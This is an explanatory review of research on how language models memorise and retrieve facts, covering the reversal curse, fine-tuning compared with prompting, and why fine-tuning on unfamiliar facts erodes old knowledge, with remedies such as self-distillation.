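Larger models needed fewer passes over about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text to memorise 90 per cent of the tokens, even when models of all sizes trained at the same learning rate. They also memorised more before they began to overfit.

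To study forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues trained a model once on a batch of text it had not seen, then went back to the ordinary training data. Memorisation of the batch fell quickly at first, then levelled off at a floor. The floor was higher in larger models, and they conclude that larger models forget less. However, the floor is a raw accuracy, so it includes tokens that a model would predict correctly without having seen the batch. Larger models predict more of these tokens, so the floor would rise with size even if no model retained anything. Training on the batch several times in a row raised the floor by about a percentage point, and at least that increase must be due to memory.

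Later work mostly uses a stricter test, in which the model gets the first 32 tokens of a training text and has to produce the next 32 exactly. A model that gets each token right with a probability of 99 per cent passes only about 72 per cent of the time (0.99³² ≈ 0.72). *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. The models failed to reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the texts that earlier researchers had listed as memorised by the same models, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers.

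Eichin and colleagues separate memorised texts that occur more than five times in the training data from those that occur five times or fewer. In the 1B model, the loss on the frequent texts fell below that of comparable texts after 256 updates. The loss on the rare ones did so after 1,000 updates, which is less than one per cent of training. To explain why most texts need the repetition, the researchers simulated updates at saved checkpoints and compared their direction with the gradient of each memorised text. Updates from other training data tended to raise the loss on the frequent texts, so the model kept forgetting them and needed to see them again. On average, the same updates did not raise the loss on the rare memorised texts. The interference was weaker in larger models, which is better evidence than the floor that they forget less.

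Eichin and colleagues also say that their results contradict the claim that larger models memorise faster. The two studies are hard to compare on this point because Tirumala and colleagues tracked all the training text, while Eichin and colleagues picked, for each model, texts that the finished model had memorised. A larger model could memorise far more text in the same time without memorising the texts selected for it any sooner.

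### Facts that a model stores but cannot retrieve

None of this shows whether a model can use the facts in a text it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a six-sentence biography that stated their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The person's full name appeared only in the first sentence. They trained a small model from scratch on only the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning taught the model the question format, but the answers about the tested people could only come from their biographies.

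The comparison between one wording and several is fair because the amount of training stays the same. Training ran for 80,000 updates on batches of 96 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 3.9 billion tokens. One biography per person comes to 7.3 million tokens in total, so each person's biography appeared in training roughly 540 times. When each person had five different biographies, each biography appeared about 108 times.

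| Biographies per person | Wording | Order of the sentences | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | The same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | One | Random | 4.4% |
| 5 | The same in all five | Random | 70% |
| 5 | Different | The same for everyone | 41% |
| 5 | Different | Random | 96.6% |

The score rose from 9.7 per cent to 41 with new wording alone, and to 70 when the sentences were shuffled but not reworded. Paraphrasing therefore doesn't explain the whole rise to 96.6 per cent, although people often cite it as the cause. Sentence order also accounts for much of the 9.7 per cent. The birth date always came first, right after the name, and the model got it right for 33 per cent of people, compared with an average of about 5 per cent for the other five facts.

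The models trained on one biography per person had memorised the text almost perfectly. During pretraining they predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99 per cent accuracy. A larger model, more training passes and many fine-tuning settings did not help them use the facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li used linear probes to find out why. When a model had been trained on a single biography of each person, a probe could hardly predict the person's employer from the model's activations until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular birth date, city, university and subject, and a question that gives only the person's name contains none of those cues. When a model had been trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies of each person, the probe could predict all six facts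 almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text, so the model must have linked them to the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that fine-tuning is often too late to make badly stored facts retrievable, but that may be too pessimistic for models already trained on web text. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, although each person still had only one biography, with its facts in a fixed order. A model's other training data evidently affects how it stores a text, and an ordinary pretrained model has been trained on text about millions of people in many different wordings.

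### One direction only

Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model a name and asked for the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) also gave the description and asked for the name. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called *A Journey Through Time*. In 30 of the facts the name came before the description, and in another 30 the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, all with the same order.

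When tested in the same order as its training, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave the right description for a name 50.0 per cent of the time and the right name for a description 96.7 per cent of the time. When tested in the opposite order, it scored 0.1 and 0.0 per cent on the same two tasks. The log-probability of the correct name was no higher than that of a random name from the dataset, so the model had not even partly learned the facts in that direction. Adding other facts in both orders, to show the model that such sentences can be reversed, didn't help, and neither did a larger dataset.

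The training objective makes this less surprising. A model trained on a sentence that begins with "Daphne Barrington" learns to predict the description from the name, but it isn't trained to predict the name from the description because the name comes first. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in texts, scored about 80 per cent on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0. But filling in gaps doesn't solve the problem in general, since Allen-Zhu and Li's gap-filling model retrieved birth dates and subjects fairly well but did badly on most other facts. Another approach is to keep next-token prediction and change the text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once normally and once with the words in reverse order but names left intact, and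 found much better performance on reversal tasks.

Berglund and colleagues also looked for the effect in facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence, as they acknowledge, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data. The reverse test also uses only parents whom GPT-4 had named, so it selects for facts that the model can recall from celebrity to parent.

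### Training compared with reading

Models that fail at reversals after training on a fact can usually manage them when the fact is in the prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) systematically compared fine-tuning with prompting in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts, and separately put all or a large part of the set into the prompt of the same model without fine-tuning. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the wrong ones.

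When the facts about Berglund and colleagues' celebrities were in the prompt, the model scored nearly 100 per cent on reversals. After fine-tuning on the facts, it scored near zero. Each question offered one correct name and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent, which is about what the model scored before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than chance because it always preferred names that had come at the end of training sentences, whatever the question, and the correct names had come only at the beginning. A score of zero on a multiple-choice test can therefore reflect a new bias as well as a missing fact.

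The syllogism test used 69 pairs of statements about nonsense words, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon". The model then had to choose among six statements about troff and yomp. After fine-tuning on these pairs, it scored somewhat above chance, perhaps because a few kinds of syllogism follow simple word associations, but it scored much higher with the pairs in the prompt. On comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompt had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that long prompts full of nonsense words confuse the model, since its score with the facts in the prompt also fell when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names.

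Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a larger system. A model fine-tuned on 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories, modelled on real animals and objects, scored above chance on reversals. It may have inferred the answers from other facts in the articles. A model that has learned that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds, even if it has only read that birds include eagles. Putting the articles in the prompt did not always work better than fine-tuning. With a smaller Gemini model, it led to worse results on syllogisms from this set.

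Their remedy is to have a model reason about the training data before fine-tuning. They prompt it to rephrase and reverse each sentence, or to work out what follows from a document given all the others, and add the results to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity reversals, this raised the fine-tuned model's score from near zero to about the level it reached with the facts in the prompt, and on syllogisms it did even better. The method takes extra computation during training, but afterwards the model can answer without the facts in the prompt.

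### The task the model trains on

Developers can also turn the same facts into different training tasks. Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, took 126 facts about events of 2024, such as the Olympic Games and the fall of the Assad regime, and fine-tuned five models on each of four tasks. They tested every model with one direct question per fact, which avoided the wording of the training question, and with one broader question that required applying the fact. Most models had answered 5 to 10 per cent correctly before training. The averages over the five models are:

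| Training task | Direct questions | Broader questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about the fact | 53% | 24% |
| Filling in a blank | 34% | 15% |
| Converting the fact to JSON, a data format | 20% | 16% |
| Translating the fact from French into English | 16% | 12% |

Jan and colleagues themselves give 48 per cent for question answering, which does not match their results for the individual models. They attribute the differences to how much comprehension a task demands. A simpler explanation is that the prompts for translation and conversion already contain the fact. A model can translate a French sentence about the Olympics into English without knowing who won, so the loss does little to make it store the result. A question or a fill-in-the-blank prompt leaves out the answer, so the model can lower its loss only by learning it. Similarly, Lampinen and colleagues found that the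 model learned more when they split rewritten documents into single sentences. They suggest that when a document has already stated a fact, the model can easily predict the restatement and learns little from it.

Question answering also has the advantage of resembling the test. Filling in a blank also withholds the answer but resembles the test less, and its score falls in between, so withholding the answer and resembling the test may both matter. No experiment here separates the two effects.

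After training on questions, larger models did better on direct questions. A Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights scored 38 per cent, and one with 72 billion scored 72 per cent. But even the largest still did worse on broader questions than on direct ones.

Models trained through commercial fine-tuning services show the same gap between reciting a fact and using it. Wu and colleagues' GPT models memorised nearly all their training questions. The team also tried to replace old knowledge with new, using revised medical guidelines and changes to programming tools, but average accuracy was 19 per cent on questions that went beyond the training examples. Their lack of success with Gemini 1.5 Flash probably came from the service's settings or the training data rather than the model, since Jan and colleagues got the same model to answer 54 per cent of direct questions correctly and Lampinen and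 colleagues taught it reversals.

### Explaining a text instead of paraphrasing it

Most of these experiments use facts that fit in one sentence. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* uses whole documents: twelve computer science papers, twelve court opinions and twelve medical case reports, all too new to be in the OLMo 2 models' original training data. Other language models wrote "auxiliary views" of each document, which were blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. OLMo 2 then trained on the originals alone, on the originals and nine paraphrases, on a mixture of originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views, or on auxiliary views alone. Each training set contained the same number of tokens about the documents.

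In one run, the 7B model's original pretraining resumed for 100 updates, with the new texts in every batch. The factual tests cover what is stated in a sentence of the original text, and the inference tests cover what the reader has to work out.

| Training text | Log-probability, facts | Multiple choice, facts | Log-probability, inferences | Multiple choice, inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | −14.79 | 41.3% |
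| Originals | −10.00 | 37.2% | −12.85 | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | −12.53 | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | −10.82 | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views alone | −11.99 | 42.3% | −10.62 | 50.9% |

On the facts, log-probability and accuracy rank the trained models differently. The model that never saw the originals gave their wording the lowest probability of any trained model, yet it chose the right answer most often. The gains in accuracy are modest. On 322 inference questions, the difference between 41.7 and 49.2 per cent is about 24 questions. The benefit was small or absent in a model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size up to 32 billion.

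This run used batches of 1,024 sequences, and paraphrasing gave no consistent benefit, which fits the paper's view that the general text in large batches makes paraphrasing unnecessary. That view fits Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment less well. Their batches contained only biographies, so larger batches would not have added any general text. Even when books and Wikipedia articles made up half of the training text, the model struggled to answer questions about people with a single biography. Chang and colleagues may have found no benefit from paraphrasing partly because they tracked the log-probability of sentence endings, while Allen-Zhu and Li asked questions that gave only a person's name. A model that has tied a person's employer to the preceding sentences can predict the sentence ending well but fail to answer the question.

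### Does varied wording give away the test?

If a model is trained on many paraphrases of a fact, one of them may closely match the test question. The model could then score well by reciting that paraphrase, and the apparent gain in usable knowledge would be memorisation. How far this explains the results depends on the study.

It explains little of Allen-Zhu and Li's. Shuffling the sentences added no new wording, yet it raised accuracy from 4.4 to 70 per cent. A subtler version of the objection survives, because shuffling sometimes moves a fact into the first sentence, next to the full name, which is the pairing that the question tests. With five random orders, the chance that a given fact comes first at least once is

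1 − (5/6)⁵ ≈ 60%

which is uncomfortably close to 70. But the chance is the same for five reworded and shuffled biographies, and there the model scored 96.6 per cent.

In their best control, they left the tested people's texts unchanged and added 100,000 "celebrities", with five varied biographies each, to the pretraining data. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only and tested it on the original people, who still had one biography each, with the facts in random order. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Only about one in six of the tested facts stood next to the full name, and the added data contained no new wording of any tested fact, so the model must have learned from the celebrities to attach facts to names. This learning seems to require similar texts, since the gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format.

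Berglund and colleagues' paraphrases provide another kind of control. Even after training on thirty versions of each fact, the model's accuracy on the reversed questions was zero, so varied wording does not help when none of the versions states the fact in the direction being tested. Lampinen and colleagues' remedy works because the added text does state it in that direction. They use a prompt to generate reversals, and the model then trains on statements very like those in the test. This is a good way to make a fact usable, but it shows that the model can learn inferences that are already written out, not that it can draw them itself.

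*Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* counts how often the exact answers to the factual tests appear in each kind of text. They occur 0.39 times per thousand tokens in the originals, 0.22 times in the paraphrases and 0.11 times in the auxiliary views. Only a third of the answers appear in the auxiliary views at all, compared with 70 per cent in the originals. The auxiliary views therefore can't have helped by repeating the answers more often. They are also unlikely to have helped by passing on the superior knowledge of the model that wrote them, because the strength of that model made no clear difference.

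The control is much weaker for inferences. Their answers appear nearly as often in the auxiliary views (1.07 times per thousand tokens) as in the originals (1.23), and the share of answers that appear at least once is 51 per cent for both. Counting answers also does not show whether a text states the reasoning that leads to them. In the paper's example, the test asks which quantity no longer needs estimating in a method for training language models, and the answer is "the partition function". One of the auxiliary views explains at length how the partition function cancels out. A better control would be to remove every passage that spells out a tested inference and measure how much of the advantage remains.

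## Does learning new facts damage old ones?

Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can make it give wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Researchers who study this problem call these wrong answers hallucinations, though the word usually covers any false statement that a model makes up. The damage can be severe, but how severe depends on how long the training lasts, what else is in the training data and, surprisingly, the names of the places that the new facts describe.

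### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

To measure the damage, experimenters first have to find out what the model knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) devised SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge) for this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They took short factual questions from EntityQuestions, a dataset based on Wikidata, and asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each one 170 times. Every prompt started with four solved questions of the same kind to show the format. They used ten sets of these examples, and with each set the model answered once by greedy decoding and 16 times by sampling.

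| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) | 17% |
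| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues count the top three categories as Known. An answer had to match the reference exactly, so the method can miss facts the model knows. Of 100 rejected answers they checked by hand, ten were paraphrases of the reference or differed from it only in how specific they were. Still, the Unknown label seems reliable, because when they later fine-tuned the model on one category of questions at a time, it never answered more than 3.2 per cent of the Unknown test questions correctly.

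### What Unknown facts did to PaLM 2

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on sets of 6,142 questions with answers, each set containing a different share of Unknown facts. The questions covered twelve kinds of fact, such as birthplaces, spouses and capitals. Training ran for 50 passes, after which the model answered every training question correctly. The test questions covered the same kinds of fact but different people and places, so the training data could not supply the answers. A falling test score therefore means that the model is making less use of what it knew before.

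The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the Known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the Known examples but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that language models struggle to acquire new facts through fine-tuning. But part of the difference in speed follows from how the categories are defined, because the model could already produce the Known answers at least some of the time and so had less to learn.

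The harm appeared mainly after the peak. When Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples from a training set, the score at the peak hardly changed, but the score after 50 passes was much higher. Long training on Known examples alone did little damage, so overtraining by itself can't explain the decline. They also trained models on one category at a time:

| Training data | All test questions, at the peak | All test questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, at the peak | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
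|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

Training on Unknown facts alone lowered the model's overall test score by about 12 points between its peak and the end of training. This average understates the damage, because a third of the test questions were Unknown from the start and the score on those could hardly fall. On the facts the model had known best, the score fell by 40 points.

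To relate the damage to the learning, Gekhman and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the results after each pass:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × k − 8.3 × u

Here k is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and u is the same for Unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is Known and half Unknown. Once the model has learned all the Known examples and none of the Unknown ones, the formula gives 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5 ≈ 40.6 per cent. Once it has learned everything, the formula gives 40.6 − 8.3 × 0.5 ≈ 36.4 per cent. The measured scores for such a set were 43.0 per cent at the peak and 38.8 at the end. The formula is more than two points too low both times, but it predicts the size of the fall almost exactly.

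The regression explains 86 per cent of the variation in accuracy, but many of its data points come from successive passes of the same training run. Because models learn Unknown examples late, u also partly reflects the length of training. The experiment in which Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples is better evidence that those examples cause the harm.

Training also lowered the model's accuracy on kinds of fact that the training data did not cover. For instance, training that included questions about where places are located made the model worse at saying who founded an organisation. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on seven kinds of fact that were not in the training data, compared with up to 14 points on the kinds that were.

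Stopping at the peak avoids most of the harm, but training then ends before the model has learned the new facts, so it doesn't help developers who want to add knowledge. It does suit those who only want to teach a model how to answer questions. For teaching that format, the choice of Known examples also matters. The model trained on MaybeKnown facts did best overall because it answered 70 per cent of the MaybeKnown test questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the model trained on HighlyKnown facts.

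### Why might new facts do harm?

One explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Leo Gao's post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021) traces the problem to human demonstrators who may know more than the model that learns to imitate them. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument, which The Decoder, a technology news site, illustrates with a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film. If the model has never encountered the title, training it on the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to make things up.

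Some behavioural evidence supports this. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) reports that models' wrong answers to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses in unfamiliar training examples, so changing those responses changes the errors. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to their Unknown training questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 59 per cent of the test questions at the peak and 56 per cent after 50 passes. It got 61.8 per cent of those right both times, so its accuracy on the questions it answered no longer declined. However, it also withheld some answers it could have given. It answered about 36 and then 34 per cent of all test questions correctly, compared with 43 and 39 per cent for the model trained on the original answers.

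Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, propose that the model learns to ignore the name of the person or thing in the question. Asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it has stored about that person, or it can give an answer that is common for occupations, such as "actor". If the name is little help during fine-tuning, training strengthens the second strategy. They prove this for a very small model with a single layer, in which the score of each possible answer is

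score = α × (support from the name) + (1 − α) × (support from the question's wording)

where α is the share of attention that falls on the name. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token contributes to its next prediction. A made-up example shows what a change in α can do. Suppose that the wording supports "actor" with a strength of 2, while a scientist's name supports "geneticist" with a strength of 6 if she is famous and 3 if she is obscure. With α at 0.5, "actor" scores 1.0, while "geneticist" scores 3.0 for the famous scientist and 1.5 for the obscure one, so both answers are right. If α falls to 0.3, "actor" scores 1.4. The famous scientist's profession still wins with 1.8, but the obscure one's drops to 0.9 and the model calls her an actor, although everything it had stored about her is intact.

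In the small model, each training update moves attention towards whichever part of the question better predicts the answer. A badly stored fact therefore lowers α for every question of the same kind, while a well-stored fact raises it.

To test this in full-sized models, Ghosal and colleagues built two training sets with the same three answers, "USA", "soccer" and "actor". One had questions about popular subjects, such as the car maker Chrysler, and the other had questions about obscure ones. They tested the models on questions with different answers, so repeating the training answers could not help. The models trained on popular subjects scored 44.5 per cent and those trained on obscure subjects scored 37.4 per cent. As the theory predicts, the scores differed little on the most popular fifth of the test subjects and more on the rest. Llama, one of the models tested, also placed less attention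 on names after training on the obscure subjects.

The result shows that obscure facts make worse training data than popular ones, but it does not establish that new facts destroy old knowledge. Even the lower score was well above the 20.1 per cent that prompting achieved without fine-tuning. In simulations with a small model, Ghosal and colleagues found the same effect even when every fact had already appeared in pretraining.

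Two other explanations concern storage. A model has a limited number of weights, so new facts might displace old ones when space runs out. The second explanation, called interference, is that similar facts share the same parts of the network, so learning about one place alters what the model has stored about places with similar names, even when there is plenty of space.

### A million invented places

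In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish three of these explanations: the habit of answering regardless, the lack of space and interference. They first reproduced the damage in a version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts and tested it on other HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy peaked at 93 per cent, then fell to 78 as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the Unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96 per cent. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, ended 11 to 12 points below the level they reached without Unknown facts.

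They then taught the small model which countries invented places are in, varying the number of new facts from 1,000 to a million. Some places had names made by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the choice of countries and the training method were the same for both. If fine-tuning teaches a habit of answering whether or not the model knows the answer, both kinds of name should do similar damage. If the model runs out of space, the damage should grow with the number of facts, whatever the places are called. If similar facts interfere with each other, the name-like places should do much more damage than the random identifiers.

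The model learned all the new facts in every case. Learning a million facts about places with name-like names lowered its score by 39 points on real places whose countries it had known well. Learning a million facts about identifiers lowered it by about 4 points, and learning fewer lowered it by between 0 and 4. Using invented countries or random labels as the answers, instead of real countries, made hardly any difference, so the damage depended on the name of the place and not on the answer.

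Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of the name-like names with pieces of random identifiers, and trained the model on 10,000 facts of each kind:

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities inside the model | Points lost on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
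| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

This is strong evidence against a lack of space as the explanation, at least at this scale. That explanation was never very plausible for so few facts. Picking one of about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits, so the answers to a million questions fit into roughly one megabyte, while the model's weights take up about three gigabytes. Recognising a million names takes more room than that, but the model had to recognise the identifiers too.

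The evidence against a habit of answering regardless of knowledge is weaker, because it rules out only a habit that spreads equally to all questions. A model could learn to guess only on questions that resemble the ones it learned to answer without prior knowledge. A random identifier would perfectly identify such questions, so guessing would not spread to questions about Milan. A half-scrambled name would identify them less clearly, which also fits the graded results.

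The model's wrong answers could help decide between the two explanations, without any data beyond its outputs. If learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, as Kaplan and colleagues suggest, the wrong answers should tend to be the countries of new places whose names most resemble the name in the question. A habit of guessing would more likely produce countries that are common answers in general.

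A model that has learned the countries of a million different places must be using their names, so it can't be ignoring names altogether at the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues did not set out to test this.

### What the internal measurements add

The figures for lost points are purely behavioural. The finding that the damage grows as the new names become more like real ones is also behavioural, because the experimenters made the names and know how many tokens they replaced. Testing the claim that the damage depends on overlap in the model's internal representations requires measuring activations.

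The similarities in the table are cosine similarities, which compare the directions of two lists of activations and equal 1 when the directions are identical. Kaplan and colleagues measured them before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have produced the ordering. A linear probe that distinguishes cities from other things put the four kinds of name in the same order, though only in the last few layers. One of two smaller repetitions of the probe test did not show this order.

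They also measured how far the activations for known places moved during training. In the first pass, they moved by about 5 per cent whatever the new places were called, presumably because the model was learning the question format. The movement stopped there when the new places had identifiers, but continued to about 11 per cent when they had name-like names. This is consistent with interference, but the movement could also be a side effect of whatever causes the forgetting.

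To explain why overlap should matter, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a simple memory that links a representation of each name to an answer. Learning a new fact then changes the scores of the answers for an old name by

change = learning rate × (effect on the answer) × (overlap between the two names)

If there are M new facts, the disturbance to an old fact grows with

S = M × average squared overlap

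so that both more facts and more similar names lead to more forgetting. Taken literally, with the measured similarities as the overlaps, the formula fails. For a million identifiers, S is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like names it can't exceed 10,000, since no overlap is greater than 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, yet they cost about 4 points and the name-like names about 10. One way to rescue the theory is to assume that much of the 0.45 is common to nearly all text and doesn't count as overlap between facts. Kaplan and colleagues describe their theory as qualitative and say that it predicts only which conditions lead to more forgetting, but this comparison is a prediction of that kind.

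In another experiment, they froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward blocks. The model learned 94 per cent of the new facts, and its accuracy on old ones fell to 78 per cent, the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. So updates to the attention weights, which cause the harm in Ghosal and colleagues' one-layer theory, can't fully explain it in this model. But freezing the weights doesn't guarantee unchanged attention, because attention also depends on the activations that reach it, and these can change.

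### The wording of the question

Other kinds of similarity matter besides similar names. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, tested whether the damage stays within one type of fact. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of them through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about 1,000 of those people and tested it on the other 1,000. In four further versions, they changed the fine-tuning questions about one type of fact so that they concerned the 1,000 people the model had not been taught about.

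| Type made up of new facts | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | 65.0% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| Birth year | 25.2% | 61.8% | 51.3% | 43.0% | 17.9% |
| Death year | 52.1% | 32.2% | 51.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% |
| Major | 53.9% | 62.7% | 24.4% | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| University | 52.8% | 63.5% | 50.8% | 17.9% | 14.3% |

Accuracy fell by half or more on the type that consisted of new facts, and by at most about three points on the others. It fell somewhat more for real-world facts than for the other three types, probably because the training data still contained known examples of those three types but none of the real-world questions. Accuracy also fell in a larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion weights, which lost about three quarters of its accuracy on the affected type in a version of the test.

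Dang and colleagues then varied the share of new facts within one type. A small number of new facts did much more damage when they were the only examples of their type than when known examples of the same type accompanied them. They conclude that the share of new facts within a type matters more than the overall share, which Gekhman and colleagues had varied. But removing the known examples also removes most of the model's practice with that kind of question, which may explain some of the extra damage. Its score might have fallen even without the new facts.

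To find out why learning one task damages performance on another, they taught the model reasoning tasks about unknown people and tested it on variants about known people. One task asked whether a person's birth year is odd. One variant asked in nearly the same words whether it is even, and another asked the original question in longer, different wording. Averaged over twelve tasks, performance fell by 25.6 per cent with the original wording. With similar wording, it fell by 18.8 per cent when the meaning was the same and 16.6 per cent when it was different. With different wording, the falls were 6.7 and 5.9 per cent respectively. Shared words therefore mattered far more than shared meaning. This finding is entirely behavioural, and it fits both interference and a habit of guessing triggered by similar wording.

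Dang and colleagues prefer an explanation close to that of Ghosal and colleagues. As the share of new facts rose, the model's attention to people's names fell, and so did its accuracy. Adding a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values greatly reduced the damage to the affected type and to real-world facts. But on the real-world facts, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, so loss of attention to names can't be the only cause of the damage.

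In their experiment, the harm came early. Accuracy on the affected type fell by about half after one pass and was no lower after twenty, although the model had learned only about half of the new facts after three. Similarly, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* found that recall of old facts collapsed while the model could still recall almost no new ones. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, however, most of the harm came later.

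The difference may lie in how well the model had learned the old facts. PaLM 2 had learned its HighlyKnown facts thoroughly in pretraining, whereas Dang and colleagues had only just taught their model the facts they tested, with as few as five rewordings of each biography. Gekhman and colleagues' results for less certain facts fit this explanation. Even at the peak, the model trained on Unknown facts answered only 53 per cent of the MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 70 per cent for the model trained on MaybeKnown facts. Kaplan and colleagues also found a larger loss on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones, about 21 points in their small model. Early stopping probably protects well-learned facts better than less certain ones.

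### Adding facts with less damage

Mixing old facts into the training data seems an obvious remedy, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that this kind of replay only partly prevented the rapid loss of old knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues had more success with self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model restrains the later one. They trained Qwen on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy. The original then trained on known and new facts together, with an extra term in its loss:

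loss = next-token loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

The divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the copy on the same text. The strength of the restraint is controlled by λ, which was set to 1. With this method, accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15. The model still learned 93.4 per cent of the new facts, compared with 94.6 per cent in ordinary fine-tuning.

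Restraining the weights worked much less well than self-distillation. Kaplan and colleagues tried several such methods, including a penalty for moving away from earlier weights, and also tested LoRA. The best of these left accuracy on old facts at 83 per cent, compared with 91 for self-distillation. Stronger restraints could protect more old facts, but only by preventing the model from learning most of the new ones. The relative probabilities of plausible answers seem to be what matters. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, restraining only the 76 tokens that the frozen copy rated most probable reduced the loss of accuracy from about 10 points to 3, while restraining 76 random tokens had no effect. Self-distillation also kept the movement of activations near 5 per cent, the same level as with random identifiers. Kaplan and colleagues take this as further support for interference,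 although a method that holds a model's outputs in place would probably also suppress a new habit of guessing.

Dang and colleagues instead changed the order of the training data. They trained a model on new facts and finished with a small batch of known ones, which they call KnownPatch. When the known facts made up 20 per cent of the data, the model was almost as accurate on old facts as one trained entirely on known facts, and clearly more accurate than when they shuffled the same data. The patch also helped with types of fact that it did not include. Training on known facts last could make the model forget some of the new ones, so someone who wants to keep the new facts would need to check how many the model still recalls.

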